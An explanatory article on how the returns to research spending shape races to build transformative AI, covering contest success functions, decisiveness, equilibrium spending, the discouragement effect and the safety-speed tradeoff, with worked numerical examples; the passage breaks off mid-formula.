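# How the returns to research spending shape AI races

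## What does it mean for research spending to give an advantage in an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build a powerful new form of artificial intelligence. In most formal models of such races, the goal is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Research costs money, mainly for chips, electricity and staff, so the biggest spender may get there first, but this is not guaranteed. How rivals behave depends a good deal on how strongly spending affects who wins.

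Suppose Lab A spends $20 billion a year on research, Lab B spends $10 billion, and the two are otherwise identical. The table shows their chances of finishing first (A's, then B's) in three imaginary worlds, and what happens if Lab B raises its budget. All the numbers are illustrative assumptions.

| World | B spends $10 billion | B spends $20 billion | B spends $21 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending makes no difference | 50:50 | 50:50 | 50:50 |
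| Spending helps | 67:33 | 50:50 | 49:51 |
| Spending settles the race | 100:0 | 50:50 | 0:100 |

If spending makes no difference, each lab has the same chance of winning whatever its budget. If spending helps, each lab's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, so Lab A, which starts out spending twice as much as Lab B, has a two-thirds chance. If spending settles the race, the lab that spends more always wins, so when the two are tied, an extra $1 billion raises Lab B's chance from one-half to certainty. Economists call this extreme case an all-pay auction because the loser also has to pay its bid.

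Decisiveness is how strongly an advantage in research effort or performance raises the chance of being first. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) express it as a single number in a contest success function, a formula that turns all competitors' efforts into each one's probability of winning. According to their plain-language summary of the paper, when the number is zero, each competitor is equally likely to win regardless of effort. As the number goes to infinity, the strongest competitor's chance of winning approaches certainty.

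Researchers have built models at both ends of this range. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a 2016 model of nuclear proliferation by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which research success does not depend on research effort. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game at the other end, where two companies choose in every round between a safe step, worth 1 unit of progress, and an unsafe step, worth 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then stops at random. The company with more progress wins a prize of 100, though an accident may still wipe out its gains. In a nine-round race, one unsafe step is enough to win against a rival that always plays safe.

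Luck is the main factor that keeps decisiveness low. If researchers have to search a wide space of ideas for one that works, a weaker team may find it first. If the technology is a new version of an existing one, the route is clearer and resources count for more. Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a given investment would help. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast the time remaining quite accurately. They treat this growing confidence as a sign of rising decisiveness, which is reasonable but indirect. They concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and no one has measured it directly for AI.

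### Prize, persistence and progress per dollar

Decisiveness, or how strongly spending affects who wins, is separate from how much more the winner earns. Suppose two labs are racing, the first to finish earns $100 billion, the second earns nothing, and a coin flip decides which finishes first. Decisiveness is zero. Each lab expects $50 billion however much it spends, so neither has any reason to outspend the other. Now suppose the bigger spender always wins, but first place earns $52 billion and second place earns $48 billion. Decisiveness is at its maximum, but no lab should pay more than $4 billion to move from second to first.

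A model can use separate parameters for how much a lead improves the odds of winning and how much more the winner receives. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), technological uncertainty determines how far a frontrunner's lead improves its odds. The winner's advantage, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a safe loser receives than a safe winner. With great uncertainty and a winner's advantage of 1, the model is close to a coin toss for $100 billion, where a lead hardly changes the odds even though the prize is large.

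Many AI race models describe the value of winning in terms of enmity, which is how much a competitor loses when a rival wins safely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give a team a payoff of 1 for building a successful AI itself, 0 for a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity for a rival's success. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity in this sense can be high even without hatred, simply because the technology shifts a great deal of power. By their account, even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners when developing a next-generation fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm.

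People seem to respond to both the prize and decisiveness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in earlier experiments on tournaments and contests often took more risks when doing so improved their relative performance, and also when the contest was more winner-take-all. The results of a game that combines the two, such as the one with the prize of 100, cannot on their own show which of them drives the players.

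How long a lead lasts is a separate question from who wins. The lag is the time a follower needs to match what the leader has already reached. Lab A might be certain to win because it spends more, but Lab B might catch up two months later. Or Lab A might win by luck and stay ahead for decades. The word "decisive" can refer to either question. In race models, decisiveness concerns who finishes first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a "decisive advantage", which concerns what happens after the race.

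First place is usually worth more when rivals take longer to catch up, but winning guarantees neither a lasting lead nor a prize. Classic models of patent races assume that the first inventor gets the patent and the market dominance that comes with it, while the runner-up disappears. But *Publish or Perish*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that a firm may publish its findings strategically to prevent a competitor from getting a patent. A competitor that is ahead in research can therefore still fail to get the patent.

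Decisiveness also differs from how much progress a dollar buys. Economists measure the latter by the research elasticity, the percentage rise in the pace of progress from a one percent rise in research input. If both labs in the opening example double their budgets, Lab A still spends twice as much as Lab B. The odds depend on this relative spending, so they stay the same in all three worlds. But both labs may finish years sooner, because the finish date depends on absolute spending.

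The effect of spending on research speed can differ sharply from its effect on the chance of winning. Suppose Lab A spends twice as much as Lab B, but the elasticity is only 0.1, so its research is just 7 percent faster. On a project that would take Lab B ten years, Lab A finishes about eight months ahead. That is a poor return on a doubled budget, but if luck plays no part, Lab A wins every time. With an elasticity of 1, Lab A would work twice as fast and might still lose if the crucial discovery came at random.

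Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing AI companies with separate quantities for contest sensitivity, the prize share and the research elasticity. Gan assumes a prize share of one half and an elasticity of one half, which means that four times the computing power doubles the pace of research. Gan sets contest sensitivity, the counterpart of decisiveness, to the value at which racing labs would choose to put 50 percent of their computing power into research. That 50 percent is also an assumption, so the fitted value shows how sensitive the contest would have to be for labs to behave this way, but does not establish how sensitive it is.

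### Two meanings of a "level" race

In the table, the odds are 50:50 either when spending makes no difference or when the two labs have equal budgets, however much spending matters. The odds alone don't distinguish these cases, but they have opposite effects on the incentive to race. A lab gains little by spending more if spending hardly matters, whereas a small increase can tip the outcome if spending does matter and the labs are equally strong.

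Dafoe proposed thinking of competitive pressure as a slope, the rate at which a competitor's chance of winning rises with its own investment while its rival's investment stays fixed. He was replying on the Effective Altruism Forum to a reader of his essay *AI Governance* (2020), which says that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. The reader objected that competition often doesn't do this, since customers will pay more for safe cars and baby products, and thought the real trouble with AI is that an unsafe system endangers people who neither built nor bought it. Dafoe agreed that harm to outsiders makes things much worse, but argued that competition can erode safety even when the risk falls only on the competitor.

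Extra research spending doesn't change a side's chance of winning when luck alone decides the race, as in a lottery, or when one side is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can raise that chance sharply when the rivals are close and investment improves performance.

Suppose each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If two labs spend the same amount and one of them adds 10 percent, its chance rises from 50 to about 52.4 percent. If one lab spends ten times as much as the other, a 10 percent increase by either changes its chance of winning by only about 0.8 percentage points. If the winner is instead chosen by a lottery that ignores spending, the same increase has no effect. If the lab that spends more always wins, the increase raises the chance of one of two equal labs from 50 percent to 100, but doesn't help a lab that is outspent ten to one.

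The incentive to spend more depends on the prize as well as the slope. A lab has to multiply the gain in its chance of winning by how much more first place is worth than second, then compare the result with the cost. Labs will therefore race little if either the slope is flat or the prize is trivial.

### Trading safety for speed

A competitor can try to gain an advantage in a race by giving up safety as well as by spending money. The safety-performance tradeoff is the choice between making a system safer and making it more capable or available sooner. Dafoe's answer to the car example is that some safety measures help a product win, so competition will supply them. The tradeoff concerns the other precautions, which do not improve performance.

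In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability, chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and receives a score equal to its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score is certain to win, which is the 100:0 case. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster.

The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead before either side chooses how much safety to give up. Say the leader's capability is 0.9 and the laggard's is 0.6, a gap of 0.3. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.6, its score is 0.9 minus 0.6, or 0.3. A laggard that cuts safety to 0.2 scores 0.4 and overtakes it, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster. These numbers are invented, and a leader that expected the cut would respond. If the race were a pure lottery, the same cut would leave the laggard's chance of winning at one half and only add danger. The temptation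 to cut safety therefore depends on decisiveness and the gap together. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, when rivals know each other's capabilities, the temptation is strongest at a gap of zero.

Neither of these models lets a competitor buy more capability during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as fixed by attributes such as national income and military expenditure, because they argue that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its budget much. Decisiveness in their model therefore describes how performance affects who wins. To work out how a research budget affects who wins, one also needs the research elasticity, to determine how much money improves performance.

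### Where the idea came from

Economists studied such races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Patent races* (Belleflamme, 2014) describes a patent race as two or more firms pursuing the same new product or process. Gan builds on earlier work on these races by Loury (1979), Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), and Harris and Vickers (1987). Contest theory is a more general treatment of rivals who spend resources to improve their odds, and scholars have applied its formulas to wars as well as innovation. In 2003 Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe connected the two literatures in an article on the strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation and patent-race games.

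Armstrong and colleagues added the feature that distinguishes most AI race models, a disaster that harms everyone and becomes more likely as the winner takes fewer precautions. Being first matters so much in their model because they assumed that the first AI would be "very powerful and transformative".

Later work relaxed the assumption of a certain winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues observed that leading AI labs regularly published their results and invested significantly in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They explained this partly by luck in the research process, so they built a model in which decisiveness can take any value. Other researchers focused on how far apart rivals are. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examined pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford, Trager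 and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, asked when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off on deploying unless it catches up.

These models were designed with states in mind. By 2026 researchers were also modeling companies, as in Gan's model and another by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may sometimes support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

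## How is the link between spending and winning written as a formula?

The three imaginary worlds of the opening example differ only in one number of a single formula. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which rivals spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly, and economists call it the Tullock form or ratio form. If competitor i spends xᵢ, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

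The exponent r is the decisiveness. To find a lab's chance, raise every budget to the power r and take that lab's share of the total. If Lab A spends $20 billion and Lab B $10 billion, the formula gives these chances:

| Exponent r | Lab A wins | Lab B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 5.9% |

If Lab A spends twice as much as Lab B, it is four times as likely to win when r = 2, and about 1.41 times as likely when r = 0.5. If the two labs spend equally, a 1% increase in one lab's spending raises its chance of winning by about r/4 of a percentage point. *Contest Functions*, a survey of such formulas by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, identifies the even lottery as the limit when r falls to zero and the all-pay auction as the limit when r grows without bound.

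Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that when r is below 1, each extra dollar adds less to a side's chance of winning than the dollar before. When r is above 1, a side that is far behind gets increasing returns at first. By his formula, they last until it spends 58 percent as much as its rival if r = 2, and 88 percent as much if r = 4. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) labels exponents of 1 or more "rich-rewarding" and lower ones "poor-rewarding". In a poor-rewarding contest, the poorer side is still less likely to win, but its chance of winning is higher than its share of the money. In the table, Lab B has a third of the money and wins 41.4 percent of the time at r = 0.5.

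### Leads in performance

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a different formula, which compares performance instead of money. If two competitors have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

p₁ = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·(k₁ − k₂)))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness. Only the difference between k₁ and k₂ matters. Performance is again capability minus safety, so a competitor that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9 gains 0.1. Against an otherwise equal rival, a lead of 0.1 wins 52.5 percent of the time at m = 1, 64.6 percent at m = 6 and 99.3 percent at m = 50. In one set of simulations Emery-Xu and colleagues treat 5 as moderate decisiveness and 10 as high, which would turn the same lead into chances of 62.2 and 73.1 percent. They assumed these values in order to explore the model and did not estimate them from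 any race.

The size of m has meaning only relative to the units of performance. If capability and safety were scored out of 100 instead of 1, every m would shrink by a factor of 100 and nothing else would change.

The two formulas are the same when performance is the natural logarithm of spending, because exp(m·k) is then exp(m·ln x), or x to the power m, which is the first formula with r = m. Lab A's doubled budget then gives it a lead of ln 2, or about 0.693, and at m = 1 it wins 66.7 percent of the time, as in the table. If performance rises more slowly, for example by half a unit for each unit of the logarithm of spending, r is half of m.

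The choice between ratios and differences therefore depends on what one can measure. With the ratio form, multiplying all budgets by ten does not change the odds, which suits an industry whose budgets grow by large factors. The difference form suits raw dollars poorly. If m is 0.1 per billion dollars, Lab A would win 73.1 percent of the time when it spends $20 billion against $10 billion, and also when it spends $110 billion against $100 billion, although its proportional advantage is only a tenth as large in the second case. Differences work better for leads in months and for quantities without a natural zero, such as test scores.

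Hirshleifer based his argument for the difference form on warfare. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything. Under the difference form, that side still has a chance of winning, or a share of the spoils. With a parameter of 0.04, this is 6.7 percent against an opponent that commits 66 units. He thought the ratio form suited idealised battlefields, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. The ratio form's treatment of zero spending is hardly a flaw for research budgets, since a lab with no chips and no staff will not build transformative AI.

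### Deriving the exponent from research

Neither formula explains why decisiveness is high or low. For that, one needs a model of how research succeeds.

Suppose a single discovery ends the race, and a lab that spends x has a random chance of making it at any moment, with an average rate of xᵉ per year, where e is the research elasticity. A lab that has searched for five years without success is therefore no closer than on its first day. Whenever the first discovery comes, the chance that Lab A made it is Lab A's rate divided by the sum of both labs' rates. This is the ratio form with r = e. If the elasticity is 0.5, Lab A's doubled budget makes its discovery rate 1.41 times the other lab's, and it wins 58.6 percent of the time.

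Baye and Hoppe (2003) showed in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* that, under certain conditions, rivals in a patent race face the same choices and payoffs as rivals in a Tullock contest. As Jia and colleagues summarise the proof, the first inventor wins a fixed prize, and each firm's spending sets its hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding at any moment if nobody has succeeded yet. The two games become equivalent as the discount rate approaches zero, if the prize is not too large and the exponent is at most 1. With a positive discount rate they differ, because spending also brings the prize sooner, which is then worth something even to a firm without a rival.

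Baye and Hoppe's other case is an innovation tournament. Each firm pays for trials, each trial yields an idea of random quality, and the best idea wins. If Lab A runs 20 trials and Lab B runs 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to produce the best idea, so Lab A wins two times in three, and the exponent is exactly 1. More trials also make the winning idea more valuable, so the prize is not fixed in this version.

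Neither game produces an exponent of 2 or 4. With constant or diminishing returns to spending, a race for one random discovery is never more decisive than a lottery in which each dollar buys a ticket. Higher exponents require a contest in which luck has less effect on who wins.

To let the amount of luck vary, suppose a lab's progress by some date is xᵉ multiplied by a random factor. The logarithm of progress is then e·ln x plus random noise. Let the noise follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws. Its scale, b, sets how widely luck varies. The chance that one lab's progress exceeds its rival's again takes the ratio form, with r = e/b. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same kind of noise, with a scale of 1/m. The race for a single discovery is the special case b = 1, if progress is measured as speed.

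These are Lab A's chances with twice Lab B's budget, for illustrative values of both quantities:

| Research elasticity | Much luck (b = 1) | Some luck (b = 0.25) | Little luck (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 80% | 97% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 94.1% | 99.9% |

One standard deviation of good luck multiplies progress by 3.6 when b = 1, but by only 1.14 when b = 0.1. High decisiveness therefore requires strong returns to spending, little luck, or some of both. Calculating r requires an estimate of b as well as of the elasticity.

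The Gumbel distribution is used mostly for convenience. Jia and colleagues report a proof that, with more than two competitors, only this distribution of luck, the one in the example above, produces the ratio form exactly. Normally distributed noise leads to the probit, which has no simple closed form. The choice matters little in practice because, according to a survey they cite, telling the probit and the logistic apart would take an unrealistic amount of data.

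### One breakthrough or many steps

A race can also become more decisive when it has more steps. Suppose each team must complete a fixed number of steps in order, and each step is completed at a random time, as before. The table shows how often the faster team finishes first when it works twice as fast as the other team, and when it works 1.41 times as fast, which is the speedup from doubling spending at an elasticity of 0.5.

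| Steps to the finish | Twice as fast | 1.41 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 77.7% |

The faster team is more likely to win a race with many steps than a race with one, because good and bad luck partly cancel over many steps while the advantage in speed applies at every step. At an elasticity of 1, a team with twice its rival's budget has about the same odds in a five-step race as the ratio form gives with r = 2.6, even though each step on its own has an exponent of 1.

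This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that teams do not share their steps. If each team publishes every step as soon as it finishes, both begin the next step together, so only the last step decides the race and the faster team's chance of winning returns to 66.7 percent, however many steps there are. The second is that luck at one step is independent of luck at the next. A team that has bet on the wrong approach may be slow at every step, and a longer race will not make up for that.

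Dividing a race into steps also allows one team to be ahead. In a race for a single random discovery, past work does not affect the chance of future success, so neither team can lead. In a three-step race between two equally fast teams, the first to complete a step raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68.8 percent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* allows for a lead in another way, by making a firm's hazard rate depend on the total time it has spent on research. In that model, current spending helps only by adding to this experience.

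### The axioms behind the formulas

Economists have also derived formulas by listing properties that a contest should have and finding the formulas that satisfy them. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) does this for both forms. The key property is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two competitors depend only on their own efforts. For example, if Lab C joins the race with $10 billion and r = 1, Labs A, B and C have 50, 25 and 25 percent chances of winning. Lab A is still twice as likely to win as Lab B, as it was before Lab C joined.

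Given this property, the ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, and the logistic form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these conditions scale invariance and translation invariance, and characterises a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two.

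Independence is the most doubtful of these properties for AI. Suppose Labs B and C pursue the same technical approach and Lab A pursues a different one. If the shared approach works, B and C are likely to succeed at about the same time, so C's entry reduces B's chance of winning by a larger proportion than A's. But the formula reduces both chances by the same proportion. Jia and colleagues note that some empirical studies found that the property fails in many real contests.

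The basic formulas also give competitors who spend equally an equal chance of winning, which ignores differences in talent. Jia and colleagues describe a version that multiplies each competitor's term by a weight. At r = 1, if Lab B's researchers get twice as much out of each dollar as Lab A's, Lab B's $10 billion counts as much as Lab A's $20 billion and the race is even. Without a separate measure of talent, an observer could mistake this race for one in which spending makes no difference.

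### Names for the same quantity

Different papers have different names for the parameter, and some of them mislead. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter". *Contest Dynamics* lists "technology parameter" and also "elasticity", which invites confusion with the research elasticity. Jia's work refers to it as the "noise" of a contest, although a higher value means less noise. These are the names and values in three recent papers on technology races:

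| Work | Name | What the formula compares | Values | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Decisiveness | Performance | 5 and 10 in one set of simulations | Assumed |
| Gan | Contest sensitivity | Arrival dates in months | 0.075 | Fitted to an assumed research share |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Technological uncertainty | Capability, less a cost for safety | 0.1 and 0.2 | Assumed |

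Gan's 0.075 can't be compared directly with a decisiveness of 10, because it applies to each month of lead. In Gan's three-lab race, arriving a month before two tied rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 percent, and arriving a year before them would raise it to 55.2 percent.

The exponent r can also be estimated roughly from Gan's figures. In the calibration, a lab that halves its research computing power finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. A lab whose only rival uses half as much would therefore lead by 4.1 months and win about 57.6 percent of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44. This link between spending and winning is weak, weaker than in the one-ticket-per-dollar lottery, but the labs in Gan's model still race hard because half of the total reward depends on the contest and each lab bears only part of the danger. The estimate depends on all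 of Gan's assumptions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a race whose outcome becomes deterministic as technological uncertainty approaches zero. Less uncertainty means more decisiveness, because dividing a lead by an uncertainty of 0.1 is the same as multiplying it by 10. But the paper defines the term as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, not as luck in who gets there first. If the technology might be impossible, the natural change to the formula is to allow for a race that nobody wins. Jia and colleagues describe a version that does this by adding a constant to the denominator. With budgets of $20 billion and $10 billion, r = 1 and a constant of 10, Lab A wins 50 percent of the time, Lab B wins 25 percent, and nobody wins the remaining 25 percent, while the labs' odds against each other stay at two to one.

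### Can one number describe a changing field?

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that decisiveness stays fixed throughout the race and that both sides know it. But decisiveness may change as research progresses. Their example of the atomic bomb suggests that it rose as physicists resolved the main unknowns, and they propose a model with varying decisiveness as the next step.

The derivations above show that decisiveness can also fall. In a five-step race between two teams, one twice as fast as the other, the faster team starts with an 85.5 percent chance of winning. If the slower team is lucky and they are tied with one step left, the faster team's chance drops to 66.7 percent, because there are no longer enough steps for luck to even out. As the finish approaches, uncertainty about each step shrinks, which raises decisiveness, but fewer steps remain, which lowers it. The theory doesn't determine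 which effect will be larger in AI research.

When the exponent r is uncertain, no single value of r gives the right average in every case. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4. A lab with twice its rival's budget then wins about 76 percent of the time on average, as it would if r were about 1.7. But when two labs have equal budgets, on average a little extra spending raises a lab's chance of winning as much as it would if r were 2.25.

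The objection is therefore correct if r is supposed to be a constant of nature. It is weaker if r describes one stretch of research towards a stated finish line, given the remaining steps, the role of luck and the returns to spending at that time. A modeller can then recompute r when any of these changes. A competitor can act only on what it believes the decisiveness to be, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that rivals may hold different beliefs about it.

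Fitting the exponent r to data is harder than updating it. A single race isn't enough, because the best-fitting r would be infinite if the bigger spender won and zero if the smaller spender won. Jia and colleagues warn that even with many contests to compare, researchers rarely observe effort directly and have to use stand-ins such as money or troop numbers. Effort also depends on the score, since a side that is far ahead or hopelessly behind may ease off. When Jia compared contest formulas using professional basketball results, he discarded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters.

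## How much do rivals spend, and who drops out, as the link grows stronger?

A lab that knows how spending changes its odds can work out how much to spend. Suppose two identical labs compete for a prize of 100, which is how much more first place is worth than second. Each sets its research budget once, without seeing the other's, and the loser gets no money back. The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative assumptions.

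When the two labs spend the same amount, a 1 percent increase in one lab's budget raises its chance of winning by about r/4 of a percentage point, where r is the decisiveness. With a prize of 100, that gain is worth r/4. Increasing the budget is worthwhile as long as the extra 1 percent costs less than r/4, which is true until the budget reaches 25r. When both labs spend 25r, neither can gain by changing its budget alone, which economists call an equilibrium. Each lab spends 12.5 when r = 0.5, 25 when r = 1 and 50 when r = 2.

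For n identical labs and a prize of V, the same reasoning gives

spending per lab = r(n − 1)V / n²

With more rivals, each lab spends less, but total spending rises. At r = 1 and a prize of 100, two labs spend 25 each, three spend 22.2 each and ten spend 9 each, for totals of 50, 66.7 and 90.

The formula multiplies decisiveness by the prize, so a small prize keeps spending low even when money strongly affects who wins. If first place is worth only $4 billion more than second, each lab spends $2 billion at r = 2. Gan's assumptions imply an exponent of about 0.44, at which two equal labs would each spend 11 percent of the prize.

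### When no fixed budget is stable

At r = 2, two equal labs spend the whole prize between them. Each pays 50 for an even chance of 100, so it expects to break even. At r = 3, the formula gives 75 each, so each lab would expect to lose 25 and would do better to spend nothing. But if one lab spends nothing, the other needs only a token budget to win, and the first could then beat it cheaply, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

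With more labs, this happens at a lower decisiveness. As *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* explains, n equal rivals can't all keep to the formula once r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three rivals and about 1.1 for ten. Some may then stay out. If three identical labs compete at r = 1.75, there is an equilibrium in which two spend 43.75 each and the third spends nothing. The third lab is just as good at research, but because the other two are already spending, any budget it chose would lose money on average.

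*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 1994) proves that when r is above 2, two equal rivals have an equilibrium in which each picks its budget at random, with some budgets more likely than others. On average, the two together never spend more than the prize is worth, and if they can choose budgets of any size, they spend exactly that much. Between two equals, therefore, average spending stops rising at r = 2. Real labs wouldn't set their budgets at random, but the result also makes sense if neither lab can predict what the other will spend.

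The all-pay auction, where the bigger spender always wins, is the easiest case to check. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each picks a budget between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A budget of 60 then beats the rival 60 percent of the time, so it wins 60 on average and costs 60. Every other budget in the range also breaks even, so neither lab has a reason to prefer one. Average spending is 50 each, but the total in a single race can be anything from almost nothing to almost 200, and it exceeds the prize half the time. The labs can therefore spend more than the prize between them even when both follow the best strategy available.

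### Unequal rivals and the discouragement effect

Now suppose Lab A values the prize at 100 and Lab B values it at 50. A 1 percent larger budget raises a lab's chance of winning by r × p × (1 − p) percentage points, where p is its current chance. This gain is the same for both labs, since one lab's p is the other's 1 − p. It is worth twice as much to Lab A, so Lab A spends twice as much. At r = 1, Lab A spends 22.2, Lab B spends 11.1, and Lab A wins two times in three.

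*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes the equilibria at the other extreme. The prize is worth 50 to Lab B, so Lab B never spends more than that. Lab A could win for certain by spending just over 50, so Lab B has little to gain from competing. In equilibrium, Lab B spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks any budget up to 50. Lab A always picks a budget in the same range. Lab A wins whenever Lab B stays out and half the time when Lab B competes, which is 75 percent of the time overall.

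The table compares this pair with two equal labs that both value the prize at 100. Where budgets are random, it gives averages.

| Decisiveness r | Total, equal labs | Lab A spends | Lab B spends | Total, unequal labs | Lab A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 18.2 | 58.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 66.7% |
| 1.25 | 62.5 | 26.0 | 13.0 | 39.1 | 70.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% |
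| Infinite | 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% |

When the labs are equal, their total spending rises with decisiveness until it equals the value of the prize. When they are unequal, total spending rises at first and then falls slightly. Above an r of about 1.38, Lab B can't break even with any fixed budget, so it sometimes stays out of the race. At r = 2, it stays out half the time.

Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker rival cuts its spending because it expects to lose, which lets the stronger one spend less too. As a result, total spending can fall when one competitor values the prize more. Suppose both labs value the prize at 50, and then Lab A's valuation doubles while Lab B's stays the same. At r = 1, total spending rises from 25 to 33.3, but in the all-pay auction it falls from 50 to 37.5.

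A lower valuation can also represent lower ability, as Baye and colleagues point out in the 1996 article. A lab that values the prize at 100 but pays twice as much for each unit of research faces the same choice as a lab that values it at 50. If Lab B were at this disadvantage, it would buy 11.1 units of research at r = 1 and spend 22.2 on them, the same amount as Lab A, but Lab A would still win two times in three.

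Weaker labs are also more likely to drop out when there are several of them. If three labs value the prize at 100, 80 and 60, all three compete at r = 1, and the weakest spends 7.6 for a 15 percent chance of winning. In the all-pay auction, the weakest spends nothing. The other two spend a combined 72 on average, and the strongest wins 60 percent of the time. Only the top two labs compete in an all-pay auction among three or more labs of different strengths.

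When one strong lab faces several equally weak ones, Baye and colleagues found a range of equilibria, so the theory doesn't determine how many of the weak labs compete. Total spending is highest when only one of them does, because the strong lab then spends the most.

### Races that last

So far each lab has chosen its budget once, as firms do in Loury's 1979 model of a patent race. The firms commit to a research investment at the start and then wait for a single random discovery. Because no firm is ever ahead in such a race, none has a reason to drop out halfway.

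Once progress accumulates, a firm can react to how far ahead or behind it is. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg and colleagues showed that even a tiny head start can make a rival quit. If luck plays no part and both firms see each other's progress, the leader can speed up whenever the follower does and stay in front, and it has less left to pay before it finishes. The follower can foresee this, so it doesn't try. Harris and Vickers reached a similar conclusion in 1985 for a race without luck, in which the follower gives up and the leader carries on alone.

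The follower stays in the race if it has a chance to leapfrog, meaning to overtake the leader before the leader can respond. It might get that chance by hiding its progress for a while, or through a lucky discovery that lets it skip ahead. Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty*. In their main model, the leader still makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

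*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) uses a version of the 1983 model that can be used to calculate the effect of a head start. Two players race to collect 16 points, with no luck involved, and the winner gets a prize of 20. In each round, a player can do nothing, buy one point for 0.2 or buy two for 0.8. If both players buy points, each gets an extra one, because firms that do research also learn from each other.

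If the players start level, both should buy two points in every round. They finish together after six rounds, having spent 9.6 in total, almost half the prize. If one starts two points ahead, an eighth of the distance, the other should quit at once. The leader then has no reason to hurry and buys one point at a time, so the race lasts 14 rounds and total spending falls by 71 percent, to 2.8.

A follower that is one point behind doesn't always quit, because it can draw level by buying two points in a round when the leader buys one. The leader could prevent this by always buying two, but that would waste money whenever the follower bought none. Each player therefore has to make its spending unpredictable, and the follower sometimes catches up.

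These results depend on what the follower knows and can do. A lab has good reason to stop if it knows it is a year behind and the leader can match any increase in its spending, but not if it suspects the leader has chosen the wrong approach. The results also assume that the follower gets nothing from finishing second. If it can sell a slightly later product at a profit, it may continue even with no hope of winning.

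### A model of the race to general AI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018) applied contest theory to AI in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence as a system that matches human intelligence and can work on any kind of problem. They concluded that only the most competitive teams will take part in a winner-take-all race, so the number of teams is "unlikely ever to be very large". They thought this was good for safety because earlier work had linked more teams to more danger.

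They call their model an all-pay contest because losers also pay, but the biggest spender doesn't always win. If two teams spend x₁ and x₂, the first succeeds with probability

p₁ = a₁x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

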